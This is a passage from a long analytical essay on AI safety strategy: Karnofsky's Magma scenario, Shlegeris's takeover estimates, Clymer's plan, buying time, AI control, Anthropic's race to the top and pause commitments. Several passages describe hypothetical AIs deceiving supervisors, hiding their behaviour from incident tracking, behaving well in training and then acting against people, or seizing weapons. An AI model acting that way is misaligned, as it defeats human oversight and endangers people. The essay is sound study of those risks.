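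Lifland and Charlotte also doubted some of the methods that Karnofsky hoped would make Magma's months of lead productive. He had argued that even a slightly better chance of catching an AI in a deception could make deception much less worthwhile for it. They replied that supervisors need to know how good they are at catching deception. If supervisors think they catch half of all deceptions but catch only 5%, they will set penalties that are far too small. If they make the penalties enormous to be safe, they will sometimes punish honest work by mistake, and the AI may learn to do nothing useful. Lifland and Charlotte were also less hopeful than Karnofsky about having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, since debates between people don't reliably lead to the truth.

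### Success by luck, and by careful companies

Karnofsky didn't think everything depended on Magma behaving well. In 2023 he argued that there was a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety barely grew and made no very surprising discoveries, an outcome he called "success without dignity". He thought early AI systems of roughly human ability might be easy to align, and could then do a great deal of safety research, find a convincing demonstration of the danger or make computers much harder to attack. Far more capable systems might follow within months, but he thought that could be enough time. He wrote that most successful human projects look like a mess from close up, and that imperfect measures can still work, as a bed net with holes can still keep out malaria.

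This makes a short lead look more useful. Karnofsky thought that every small improvement might help, and thousands of AI systems working as researchers could produce many of them in four months. Someone who thinks that safety requires a complete theory of alignment will see little value in the extra time. The argument depends on the first such systems being safe enough to trust with the work.

His "playbook" from the same year listed successful but careful AI projects as one of four kinds of work that could help, along with alignment research, safety standards and information security. A company that was competitive and unusually worried about alignment could pay for safety research, try practices that others might copy and give concerned people experience and influence. If it got several months ahead, it could also use its AI for alignment work and for measuring the danger. Security supports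 this strategy because a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model. Karnofsky thought even imperfect security might make a theft take months, which could be long enough to matter.

Karnofsky called helping AI companies the trickiest item on his list and the one with the most potential for harm. Critics argue that careful companies speed up the race, though he thought this charge was overstated. He wrote that until AI is actually dangerous, a company can nearly always argue that it needs to move fast now to do good later, and outsiders have no foolproof way to tell whether its leaders mean it. He also disclosed a conflict of interest, as his wife was the president and a co-founder of Anthropic and owned a significant stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

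### How would the company know when to pause?

In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Karnofsky (2023) told the opposite story to Magma's, in which companies build ever more powerful AI and take few precautions. Two employees argue about whether to slow down. One wants to hold off until the company can show that the risk is low. The other points to a chart on which dangerous incidents have fallen almost to zero, and says that lobbying for regulation would "burn our chance of staying on the cutting edge". The first replies that the AI systems may just have become better at not getting caught.

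Karnofsky ended the essay with a hopeful alternative, in which a company months ahead of all its competitors puts its money, its best people and its most advanced AI into safety research. A reader asked whether such a company would know when to pause after years of prioritising capabilities to stay ahead. The reader also worried that every AI company would see itself as the careful one and treat that as a reason to keep going, and asked whether companies would use tests to decide when to stop or would "know it when they see it".

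Karnofsky agreed that this was a concern. He replied that people who think about the risks constantly should, in theory, be able to make a reasonable decision. In practice, he thought there was a lot of work to do in advance to make a pause more likely, including work on safety standards. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't answer the question, and his own story shows why an answer is hard to find. Incidents could be falling because the company has made its AI safe or because the AI is hiding its behaviour, so a company that waits for an obvious warning may never get one. A company could instead promise beforehand to pause at a stated level of danger, so that the decision is at least not left to people under pressure to continue.

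### Shlegeris and the 10–20% risk

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, used Magma in a 2023 talk about what developers could do if powerful AI arrived soon. He focused on a period of one or two years that starts when AI isn't yet very important and ends with the economy doubling every month or so and people no longer able to keep up with AI systems' decisions. Magma has to get through this period with whatever methods are available.

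The simplest approach is to train a model on text from the internet and then reward it for answers that people like. Shlegeris saw two ways this could go wrong. The model might have information about the effects of its actions that its judges lack, and so learn to manipulate them. Or it might behave perfectly in training and act against people once it had real power. His improved plan was to have AI systems help with the judging, and to test whether the model takes fake opportunities to do something catastrophic.

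When he published the talk, he added that he regretted its tone. He estimated that if companies followed this kind of plan and deployed transformative AI within ten years, there would be roughly a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover. He called it "totally unacceptable" for companies to impose such a risk on the world by themselves. He had lost sight of how bad it was partly because his own estimate used to be much higher and partly because he spent so much time arguing with people who were more pessimistic. He thought the plan made sense only for developers already in an exceptionally dire situation, and that even they should work hard to find an alternative to deployment.

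This is lower than the 75% and 44% chances of catastrophe implied by Lifland's and Charlotte's figures, although the three weren't estimating exactly the same thing. The lower estimate makes Shlegeris's objection stronger, because even someone fairly optimistic about Magma's methods can think that the company has no right to use them.

Shlegeris thought that people might be able to aim for a risk of about 1%. One way to reduce the risk was to "go slower at the end", automating research over a decade instead of a single year. No company in Magma's position could do this alone, because it has two years at most and the slower pace would take about nine extra. Other developers would have to slow down too, and Shlegeris described 1% as something to reach through coordination.

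### Clymer's priorities for Magma

Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) gives Magma more explicit instructions. Clymer described the paper as an informal summary of a worldview, and "a dangerous plan for a dangerous world". His Magma exists only to reduce the risk that AI or a small group of people seizes control, even if this means doing dangerous things. It is within a few months of the frontier in early 2025, so it may not be in the lead. Clymer assumed AI would be able to take over AI research within three years, and vastly superhuman AI might follow within another year.

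Clymer's main threshold is the point at which AI makes research on AI software at least three times faster than it was with 2024 systems. He admitted that the number three was fairly arbitrary. Since research also depends on computing power, he thought this might speed up overall progress by only about 1.5 times. Until AI reaches this threshold, he thought Magma should increase its capabilities about as fast as it can and avoid any safety work that would slow it down by more than about 5%. He thought that AI would pose little extreme risk before this point, and that rivals would be unlikely to slow down if Magma did. Better models would also bring Magma revenue, influence, more relevant safety research and more persuasive demonstrations of the danger.

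In this period, Magma should spend most of its safety budget on preparation. It should warn people about the risks, prepare security strong enough to stop well-resourced states, and get ready to use AI for safety research. To show why the last of these matters, Clymer supposed that AI made safety research ten times faster for eight months. Those months would contain more than six years of progress at the old pace, but Magma could waste much of that time if it hadn't worked out beforehand how to check the AI's work.

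After the threshold, Clymer expected that Magma should probably slow down at some point, but he found it hard to say when. His tentative rules depend on what the other developers are doing:

- If a coordinated pause looks achievable, Magma should always choose it. He had in mind a pause of more than about four months.
- If no such pause is likely and Magma is keeping up with the leaders, it should stay in the race and work towards AI that can safely take over its research.
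- If Magma is about to fall decisively behind, it should "self-destruct". This means giving up its place at the frontier and putting far more of its resources into safety and advocacy while it still has some influence.

Karnofsky's Magma slows down because it is ahead, at the point when transformative AI is within reach but the company can't yet show that the AI is safe. Clymer's Magma races until AI is speeding up research, and slows down alone mainly when it is losing. The difference comes largely from their assumptions. Karnofsky gave his company a lead of 6 to 24 months, whereas a company closely matched with its rivals has almost no lead to use and can always drop out of the race later. A company six months behind has a better reason to act at once, because the leader may hand its research over to AI and be beyond anyone's influence within a few months.

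Dropping out might achieve very little, however. One reader of *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* guessed that if the leading company shut down and announced that its AI had done something extremely dangerous, the other major developers would have perhaps a 15% chance of listening. The same reader expected everyone to ignore a company that shut down when it wasn't in the lead. If that is right, shutting down would influence rivals least in the case where Clymer recommends it. Another reader suggested that the company should stay open and spend everything it has left on safety research and lobbying, which would do some good even if no rival took notice.

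## The case for buying time before dangerous AI

Karnofsky and Clymer each asked how an imaginary company should use a given amount of time. Others in AI safety thought more of the field should be trying to gain extra time. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued for this in November 2022 in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*. Until a few months earlier, they had encouraged nearly every technical person they met to work on the core problems of alignment. They now thought many of those people would do more good by delaying dangerous AI, so that others had longer to solve those problems.

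### The 2022 argument

Delaying dangerous AI by a year gives everyone in alignment research an extra year to work, whereas someone who spends a year on alignment research adds only one person's work. Larsen and colleagues thought the best researchers might be 50 to 100 times as valuable as a typical one, and that alignment research depends more on rare talent than buying time does. A competent but unexceptional researcher might therefore help most by buying time for exceptional ones, while people with promising ideas of their own should carry on with alignment.

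They estimated that about 20% of alignment researchers were already working to buy time, and recommended 40–60%. Among people who recruit and organise for the field, they recommended that 20–40% do this work instead of 10%. They roughly estimated that each hour a researcher spent buying time would yield 1.5 to 5 hours of quality-adjusted research, though they were still revising the calculation. They assumed that artificial general intelligence was probably 5 to 15 years away and that existing approaches to alignment were unlikely to work.

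That return is harder to achieve than it looks. One reader put the number of alignment researchers at about 300 and the number of people making AI more capable at about 30,000. On those figures, someone who cancels out one capabilities researcher's work for a year delays AI by 1/30,000 of a year, which gives the 300 alignment researchers a total of only 0.01 extra person-years. To gain 1.5 to 5 person-years, that person would have to slow AI progress by as much as 150 to 500 average capabilities researchers speed it up. A few people could do far better. For example, a test that led every leading company to wait a month would gain 25 person-years. But half of the alignment field is much less likely to find work that effective.

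Most of the proposed methods worked by changing minds inside AI companies. Larsen and colleagues thought that the arrival date of advanced AI depended largely on how worried the companies' leaders and researchers were, and on whether they had something practical to do about it. A week later, they listed the main options in *Ways to buy time* (2022):

- talk to the people building advanced AI, and find out which arguments they doubt
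- turn abstract arguments into experiments, such as training an AI that seems to learn one goal but has really learned another
- demonstrate deception or power-seeking in existing models, and build tests that might lead a company to hold a model back
- look for flaws in the alignment methods that companies expect to rely on
- bring safety researchers and company researchers together at events
- support the companies' own safety and governance teams
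- promote safety standards, such as not publishing discoveries that make AI more capable

A reader called Mau pointed out that the proposal included very little for governments to do, and added that competition law might stop companies from agreeing to slow down unless governments changed it.

### Three ways to change the timetable

"Buying time" can refer to three different acts. Suppose a leading company is on course to build dangerous AI in January 2030, and its closest rival will do so in July.

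| What happens | Leader arrives | Rival arrives | Lead left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | January 2030 | July 2030 | 6 months |
| Everyone slows down by a year | January 2031 | July 2031 | 6 months |
| The leader's margin grows by six months | January 2030 | January 2031 | 12 months |
| The leader spends its six months | July 2030 | July 2030 | None |

*Delaying everyone* gives safety researchers more time without changing who is ahead. *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario the AI Futures Project wrote as a recommendation, has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, discussed the plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that the world won't have enough on its current course.

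*Lengthening the leader's margin* means slowing only the rivals, which the leader can do by keeping its discoveries secret. Larsen and colleagues mentioned a published technique that had made Google's language model PaLM about 15% faster. If a leader kept a technique like that secret, and its rival worked 15% more slowly as a result, the rival would need about two extra months to do a year's work. This gives the leader more time but doesn't by itself make anyone safer.

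*Spending the margin* means the leader waits while its rivals catch up. Larsen and colleagues hoped the tests that the researcher Beth Barnes and her team were developing would lead to this. If a test showed that a finished model was deceiving people, the company could hold the model back and try to fix it. If the company also warned its rivals and they stopped too, it would delay everyone and keep its lead.

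### Time that extra staff can't replace

Some steps in research have to follow one another, so hiring more researchers can't always make up for a lack of time. Nobody can plan an experiment around a result that doesn't exist yet, or extend a theory before someone has thought of it. Larsen and colleagues called the time these steps need "serial time" and thought a shortage of it might be what limits alignment research.

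Suppose that making AI safe requires 200 person-years of work that researchers can divide among themselves. It also requires a series of steps that can be done at the same time as that work but takes five years however many people help. Fifty researchers would finish the divisible work in four years, and a hundred would finish it in two, but both teams would still need five years for the series of steps. If dangerous AI is four years away, doubling the staff would not get everything done in time, but a one-year delay would give even the smaller team enough time to finish.

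Nobody knows how much alignment research can be divided among many people. Hundreds of people can test models' behavior in parallel, but finding the right concepts for a theory of how an AI forms its goals is probably slower and harder to divide. So people who think alignment needs a new theory have the most reason to value calendar time, but they need far more of it than a company's lead provides.

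Using AIs as researchers could change this calculation. The same chain of steps that limits extra human staff might also hold up thousands of copies of an AI. But Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that automation could speed up research in ways besides adding researchers. For example, each copy could get better at the work much more quickly than a person can. An AI that thinks faster than people would also shorten any step that consists of thinking, though not the wait for a large model to finish training.

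### Objections to the post

Larsen thought the strongest argument against buying time was that delay might let less careful developers take the lead. But he and his co-authors guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others were more than six months ahead of less safety-conscious competitors. They accepted that slowing only the most careful of these companies could do harm, and preferred measures that slowed the whole field or made it harder for newcomers to enter. They also thought that practices such as outside audits could spread to new developers.

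Their final reply was that most of the danger came from having no solution to alignment at all, so they would accept a lower chance that the winner uses a solution in return for a higher chance that somebody finds one. This trade makes more sense the less likely researchers are to find a solution without a delay. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is a 10% chance that researchers find a solution in time and an 80% chance that the winner then uses it, for an 8% chance of success. A delay that changes these figures to 20% and 50% raises the chance of success to 10%. But if the chance of finding a solution starts at 60% and the delay raises it to 70%, while the chance of use again falls from 80% to 50%, the chance of success falls from 48% to 35%.

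Mau had a different objection, that the phrase implies all time is equally valuable, even though the time just before dangerous AI arrives is probably worth much more. If careful companies slow down early by using up their leads, they give up this later time for less valuable time now. Larsen and colleagues had already conceded part of this in the original post, where they thought that a year of research with AI assistants might be worth 5 to 10 times as much as a year in 2022. A general slowdown in 2022 would lack that advantage, which is one reason they liked tests that would stop a company at the last moment. *Slowing AI* presents the conflict as milder, since policies that slow dangerous AI now would mostly make similar policies more likely later. That seems right for laws, but a company that uses a month of its lead now won't have that month later.

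Other critics doubted that large numbers of people could do this work well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought that buying time was among the best things he himself could do, but that the world would get much worse if many people followed the advice. Telling people how powerful AI will be may draw them into building it, and campaigners are tempted to exaggerate. In their follow-up, the three authors agreed with many of his concerns and asked anyone considering such work to understand those concerns first.

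Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, wrote in a comment on *Ways to buy time* that he had asked at least 19 people to make a case for working on AI risk, and that only two had given arguments he didn't think were clearly flawed. He expected mass outreach to spread bad arguments, and thought that most of the useful items listed there were jobs for safety teams inside the companies. Shah was a demanding judge, and people can do good safety research without being able to defend every step of the case for it. But his result is still a problem for a plan that depended heavily on persuading experts.

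### Using AI to buy time

By 2024 some researchers expected AI systems to do much of this work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described the idea in a comment on a checklist in which Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, set out what the company would need to do for AI to go well. Greenblatt read the checklist as a plan to solve alignment completely and then leave the big decisions to governments. He worried that governments would then build wildly superhuman AI as fast as they could, and he wanted a delay of perhaps five years or more before anyone built it.

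Greenblatt's goal was to build AI systems about as capable as the best human experts, make them trustworthy enough to take over the work, and give them at least three years to decide what to do next. To get that time, he wanted to use "huge amounts of AI labor" even before the systems were fully trustworthy. Developers would rely on what he and Shlegeris call AI control, meaning safeguards that should prevent serious harm even if an AI is trying to cause it. The AI's work would help in two ways:

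- *It would make governments more willing to slow down.* AI systems could help produce convincing demonstrations of the risks, and of capabilities that threaten national security.
- *It would make slowing down cheaper.* AI systems could improve the satellite tracking of data centres and design better ways to check that countries are keeping an agreement.

The roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040* develops the same idea for a company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. AI systems would design tamper-resistant monitoring hardware, search for secret projects and perhaps build lie detectors. An AI inspector could examine a rival's data centre and report only whether the rival was complying, so that neither side had to reveal its secrets. The roadmap also includes research on weapons, such as missiles and drones that could destroy data centres, to help the leading company or country extend its lead. It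 acknowledges that this is dangerous, partly because a misaligned AI might take control of the weapons. A rival that learned of such a programme might also speed up or attack first.

In 2022, "buying time" meant people gaining time for researchers to align AI. In these plans, it means using AI that people don't yet fully trust to gain the time needed to make that AI trustworthy. Such AI can do much more work than a few hundred people can, but it becomes available late, when the company may have only months left. Even after AI designs a way to verify a treaty, governments still have to believe the evidence, negotiate terms and install the equipment, mostly one after another and at human speed. The preparation that Clymer recommended is therefore at least as important for buying time as for alignment research.

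### A verdict on the 2024 plan

*Have we already lost?* (April 2026) described the plan that its author thought the AI safety community had been following two years earlier. The first step was to get "time to burn", mainly through companies' promises to pause if their models became dangerous. Developers would then build AI that could double or triple the productivity of research without being too dangerous, and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Winning the race by many months and spending the lead was a "distant, dispreferred alternative" to the promises. One reader thought this was more the plan of the people around Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, than of the whole field.

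The author had helped write the proposal that introduced these promises, but no longer expected companies to keep them voluntarily. The second part of *Have we already lost?* said that most other companies had adopted weaker policies than Anthropic's, that many of these didn't mention withdrawing a model at all, and that Anthropic had since loosened its own. AI had also advanced quickly, which left less time for everything else. Even if companies had kept their promises, the plan would have had a gap at the end, because the community had put the least effort into working out how to turn AI labour into solutions, and many people had hoped to "wing it".

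The alternative had become more realistic. In 2024 people widely believed that Anthropic was behind OpenAI and had too little computing power to keep up. By 2026 its best models were competitive, and the third part of *Have we already lost?* described it as more plausible that the company could hold a lead of six months to a year on the way to superintelligence. Being competitive is still far from being six months ahead. The piece also estimated that Anthropic now employed more than half of the field's talent, weighted by skill, and expressed concern that few people would be left to correct the company if profit or status distorted its judgement. Some readers thought this exaggerated, since many safety organisations are independent of Anthropic. One of them replied, however, that it is much harder to make progress from outside on technical work involving the most advanced models.

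## Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic argues that a careful company should be at the front because its precautions can also make its competitors' AI safer. When the company adopts a good safety practice, rivals without it lose staff, customers or public trust, and so they adopt it too. Dario Amodei calls this the "race to the top", the reverse of a race to the bottom in which companies drop precautions to keep up with one another.

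In the second of his 2026 essays on pacing, Amodei described three ways a race to the top could work: other companies can use the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, responsible practices attract talented people and so push other companies to match them, and detailed public reports about the risks help outsiders oversee the whole industry. He also wrote that the phrase does not mean finishing a safe system before less careful developers finish theirs. That would be closer to the plan of Karnofsky's Magma. The race to the top could in principle succeed even if a rival built the most powerful AI, as long as the rival had copied enough of these safety practices.

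### From access to influence

Anthropic's early public case for working at the frontier was mainly about research. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it existed largely because somebody had to do safety research on frontier models. It argued that the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how their methods hold up as models grow. It also argued that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will probably require working on large models. Anthropic admitted that this forced a difficult trade-off, because safety research at the frontier might speed up the development of dangerous technology.

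A company that only wants good models to study has to be near the frontier but gains little from being ahead. Andy Matuschak, in his note *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, complained that Anthropic hadn't discussed how its actions would affect other labs, or why they would pay attention to its safety work. A reader replying to *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* on LessWrong thought the likely result was "an accelerated race" and wanted Anthropic to make slowing the race a top priority.

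The race to the top is an answer to Matuschak's question. Amodei gave a version of this answer at the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He said that Anthropic had been the first company with a responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter safeguards for more dangerous models, and that the others had followed within a few months. He added that sometimes a rival does something great and Anthropic follows.

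By October 2026 Amodei was writing that the race to the top had "always" been the strategy. But Zarkesh (2026), a former employee, writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that Anthropic at first wasn't sure it should work on capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see pushing forward as desirable. Zarkesh joined only in October 2024, so the early part of this account is second-hand, but it fits Anthropic's 2023 statement that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. Both accounts could be right if the aim stayed the same while the company repeatedly changed its view of how far forward it needed to be.

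### How a job offer could change a rival

Amodei's main example is recruitment. It works like this:

1. Anthropic becomes known for some responsible practice, which he calls X.
2. A candidate who has offers from several companies chooses Anthropic because of X.
3. Amodei asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason.
4. After a few candidates have done this, the other companies become much more interested in X.

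He wrote that this happens "almost without fail", and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If a rival adopts X, Anthropic no longer stands out for it and has to find something better, which would make this a race rather than a single improvement.

The mechanism is plausible, since good AI researchers are scarce and a company that loses several of them will want to know why. But Amodei named neither the practice nor the rival, so others can't check his example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but worried that candidates' explanations may be unreliable. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit its culture and may cite the practice for that reason, which leads the rival to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. Mowshowitz thought the effects were usually good anyway.

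A bigger limitation is that a rival will weigh the burden of adopting a safety practice against the harm of losing staff. Publishing a safety policy costs little, while hiring an interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, means paying salaries. Holding back a finished model for six months could lose the company its place in the market. Candidates can also see a published policy much more easily than an extra month of testing. This kind of competition is therefore likely to spread easy, visible practices much more widely than burdensome or hidden ones.

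### A lead to keep

In Karnofsky's scenario, a lead is a number of months that Magma can use up, whereas in the race to the top it is a source of influence for as long as it lasts. Amodei wrote that a leading company can pull others upward "with more force". The idea itself doesn't include a capability threshold at which the company should slow down, or a length of time for the slowdown. A company that used its whole lead for one long pause would lose some of the influence the strategy depends on.

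Amodei acknowledged the main drawback, that "being ahead also accelerates the field". When rivals see a better model, they work harder to match it, whatever they think of its maker's safety practices. He wrote in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Anthropic has sometimes put the case for leading more strongly. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI criticised the company for a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei agreed that it could have handled that matter better.

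Zarkesh described how the strategy looked from inside Anthropic. People who believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. He was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind. He also thought the company had an incentive to think poorly of its competitors, because its case for pushing ahead is weaker if they can be trusted too.

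Some observers think Anthropic does plan to slow down at a particular point. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) inferred from the company's behaviour that it plans to race until its AI is about as powerful as it can safely control, pause there to spend its lead on alignment, and then continue. CA23 expected it to have less than a month of lead to spend. Amodei doesn't describe the strategy this way, and the evidence so far can't show which account is right, because either plan would keep Anthropic at the front until late in the process.

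### What Anthropic has given up

Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. The oldest case is from spring 2022, when Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic*, a TIME profile, that the company had roughly 50 employees and that Amodei knew releasing Claude could bring it fame and fortune. Anthropic used the model for safety research instead.

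Amodei told the CFR audience that the delay lasted roughly six months. He said the company had been unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to be the one to start a race. On a podcast in February 2026, he called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

Anthropic publicly described the delay in March 2023, which is good evidence that it happened. It is harder to judge how much Anthropic lost by waiting. If released earlier, Claude might have been as successful as ChatGPT, or Anthropic, then a company of 50 people, might have struggled to serve millions of users.

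The decision is a poor example of the race to the top, though. Anthropic made it in private, when by Amodei's account only a couple of other companies could see how powerful such models were, so it put no public pressure on anyone to show the same restraint. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic had spent part of its lead and delayed the race by a few months at most. NDTV reported that Amodei called the situation a "one-time overhang", meaning that Anthropic briefly had a powerful model that the public hadn't seen. Once ChatGPT was out, holding Claude back could do much less to prevent a race, and by March 2023 Anthropic had begun to deploy it.

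The best recent case is Mythos, a class of models with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic first had these models in February 2026 but gave access only to a few partners in cyber defence until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks and made the models generally available. Amodei estimated that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*). In October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws.

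Both decisions delayed a release, so Anthropic lost customers and revenue more than research time, since its own staff could still work with the models. This fits Amodei's wording, as he claimed only to have given up parts of a *commercial* lead. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with going further in 2026 by delaying its next frontier training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety.

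Amodei made his comment about Mythos in a reply to Calvin, where Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. They included supporting California's AI safety law SB 53, refusing to sell to companies controlled from China, and using biological safeguards so strict that rivals sometimes advertise against them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that the decisions were costly but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. That could be true of Mythos, since a company that cared only about profit might also have hesitated to sell a strong hacking tool without good safeguards.

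Calvin listed nine counterexamples, including that Anthropic had started a team to design its own chips, signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, spent heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and dropped its promise to pause. Amodei replied that the business decisions were ordinary ones that predated his call for pacing, and that the policy changes gave the company necessary flexibility. But critics object to such decisions being ordinary, because if influence depends on being at the frontier, huge spending on speed becomes part of the safety strategy. The sacrifices on Amodei's list are decent evidence that the company is sincere, but they can't show whether it has done more to make the field safer than to make it faster.

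### Have rivals copied anything?

Published safety frameworks are the best-documented case. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and later reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the AI governance organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies with such frameworks by 2026 and says that many of them modelled theirs on Anthropic's. The frameworks also helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

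The timing and similar structure suggest copying. However, the commentary *Two Anthropics* argues that some of the similarity may have arisen because large labs under similar regulatory pressure developed similar frameworks in parallel. Probably both happened, since a company expected to produce a safety framework will find it easier if one already exists. Even CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, accepts that it has probably improved some competitors' practices.

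Similar documents don't guarantee similar behaviour, and most of the other policies are weaker than Anthropic's, as *Have we already lost?* noted. Better evidence comes from classifiers, AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic built them to block help with biological and chemical weapons, and reported that some other companies had since introduced similar ones. Classifiers can annoy legitimate customers, so a company is less likely to add them just for show. But a company worried about its own models might have built them without Anthropic's example.

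The most expensive practices have spread least, as we would expect from the recruiting mechanism. Anthropic had hoped that when its models reached a dangerous level of ability, it could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it conceded that this mostly hadn't happened. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't use those tests to show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Anthropic therefore had a weak case for persuading its rivals.

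Companies can also follow a rival that weakens its commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pause promise, arguing that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Williams and Freund worried that others would use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They welcomed a new pledge in the same policy that doesn't require Anthropic to have a lead. Under it, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost.

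Other developers sometimes set the example too. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its base models predict text, with no assurance that anyone else would do the same. Zarkesh described such figures as some of the most closely guarded information at any frontier lab, and called their release "a true olive branch".

There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's *type* of safety policy spread, and some evidence that one costly safeguard did. There is much less evidence about why they spread, and none of these cases shows a rival changing its practices because it was losing recruits.

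### Two races at once

Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can lead the race to the top, and that its rivals respond to both races by copying some of its safety practices and speeding up. He considers Anthropic's "top" "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the world is getting a bad deal, in which companies copy precautions that won't be enough and leave less time to find better ones. He also used Amodei's footnote to argue against him, saying that if a company can lead the race to the top from second place, it has less reason to be first to superintelligence.

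Amodei had already given most of his answer before Mowshowitz wrote this. In his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprinted, he said he had learned repeatedly that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" when the company behind it is at the frontier. He also thinks the right choices by developers can make the risks very small, which implies that good practices are worth copying. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Still, he accepted part of the objection in September when he called for pacing, a plan he presented as a way to encourage the race to the top.

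The disagreement about second place depends partly on numbers that nobody has. Suppose Anthropic's example lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 6 percentage points if it leads and by 4 if it is a close second. Suppose its effect on the speed of the field raises the chance by 4 points if it leads and by 1 if it is second. Leading then lowers the overall risk by 2 points and coming second lowers it by 3, so Anthropic should prefer to be second. But if its example is worth only 1 point from second place, coming second leaves the risk unchanged and leading is better. Amodei may well have learned something from recruiting and policy work about how much weaker the example would be from second place, but he hasn't published a way to measure it.

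The other disagreement is about how hard it is to make AI safe. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic described three kinds of scenario. If safety is easy, it matters less whether rivals copy a leader's precautions. The race to the top is most useful if safety takes a large but achievable effort, because spreading good methods could then prevent a disaster. If safety is essentially impossible, copied precautions won't help, and Anthropic wrote that its job would then be to warn the world so that it could stop dangerous AI from being built. Mowshowitz's objection is strongest if this last scenario is close to the truth.

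Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it should act as though it might be in the pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence that it wasn't. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He didn't say what evidence would change the company's mind. Zarkesh wrote that he hadn't realized the full extent of his motivated reasoning until he left Anthropic. His experience is a good reason for a company to decide in advance what would make it stop.

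## Promises to pause if a danger threshold is reached

A developer can publish a conditional pause commitment, a promise that if its AI can do X, safeguard Y must be in place, and that the company will pause until it is. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Part of the appeal was that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on the promise, since someone who expects no danger soon should also expect the pause never to happen.

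A complete promise has six parts:

- *The trigger* is the event that activates the promise, such as a model becoming able to help a novice make a biological weapon.
- *The test* is how the developer finds out whether that has happened.
- *The required safeguard* is what the developer must have ready before it continues.
- *What stops* may be training, release or both.
- *The decision-maker* is whoever judges the test results and the safeguards.
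- *The escape clause* describes when the developer may carry on anyway.

A vague part of a promise to pause can undo the precise parts. The promise also doesn't bind a company very tightly if the company can change the terms at any time.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its 2018 Charter. It said it would stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project was "value-aligned, safety-conscious" and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

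Under this promise, a company that is behind stops competing and helps the leader. Suppose a careful company is six months ahead of OpenAI and twelve months ahead of a careless third company. If OpenAI stops competing, the careful company's lead over its nearest remaining rival doubles to twelve months, and OpenAI's staff and computers could lengthen it further. The clause doesn't oblige the careful company to spend that lead on safety, so a lot depends on OpenAI choosing the right company to help.

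OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, but most of its terms for doing so are missing or vague. Nobody has a test for whether a project is more likely than not to succeed within two years, and OpenAI would have to judge a rival mostly from the outside. The charter doesn't say who would make the decision. The promise also applies only if the other project is ahead, so a company that believes it is in front never has to step aside. The charter also says OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have an effect on society, which gave the company a reason to conclude that no rival was both close enough and careful enough.

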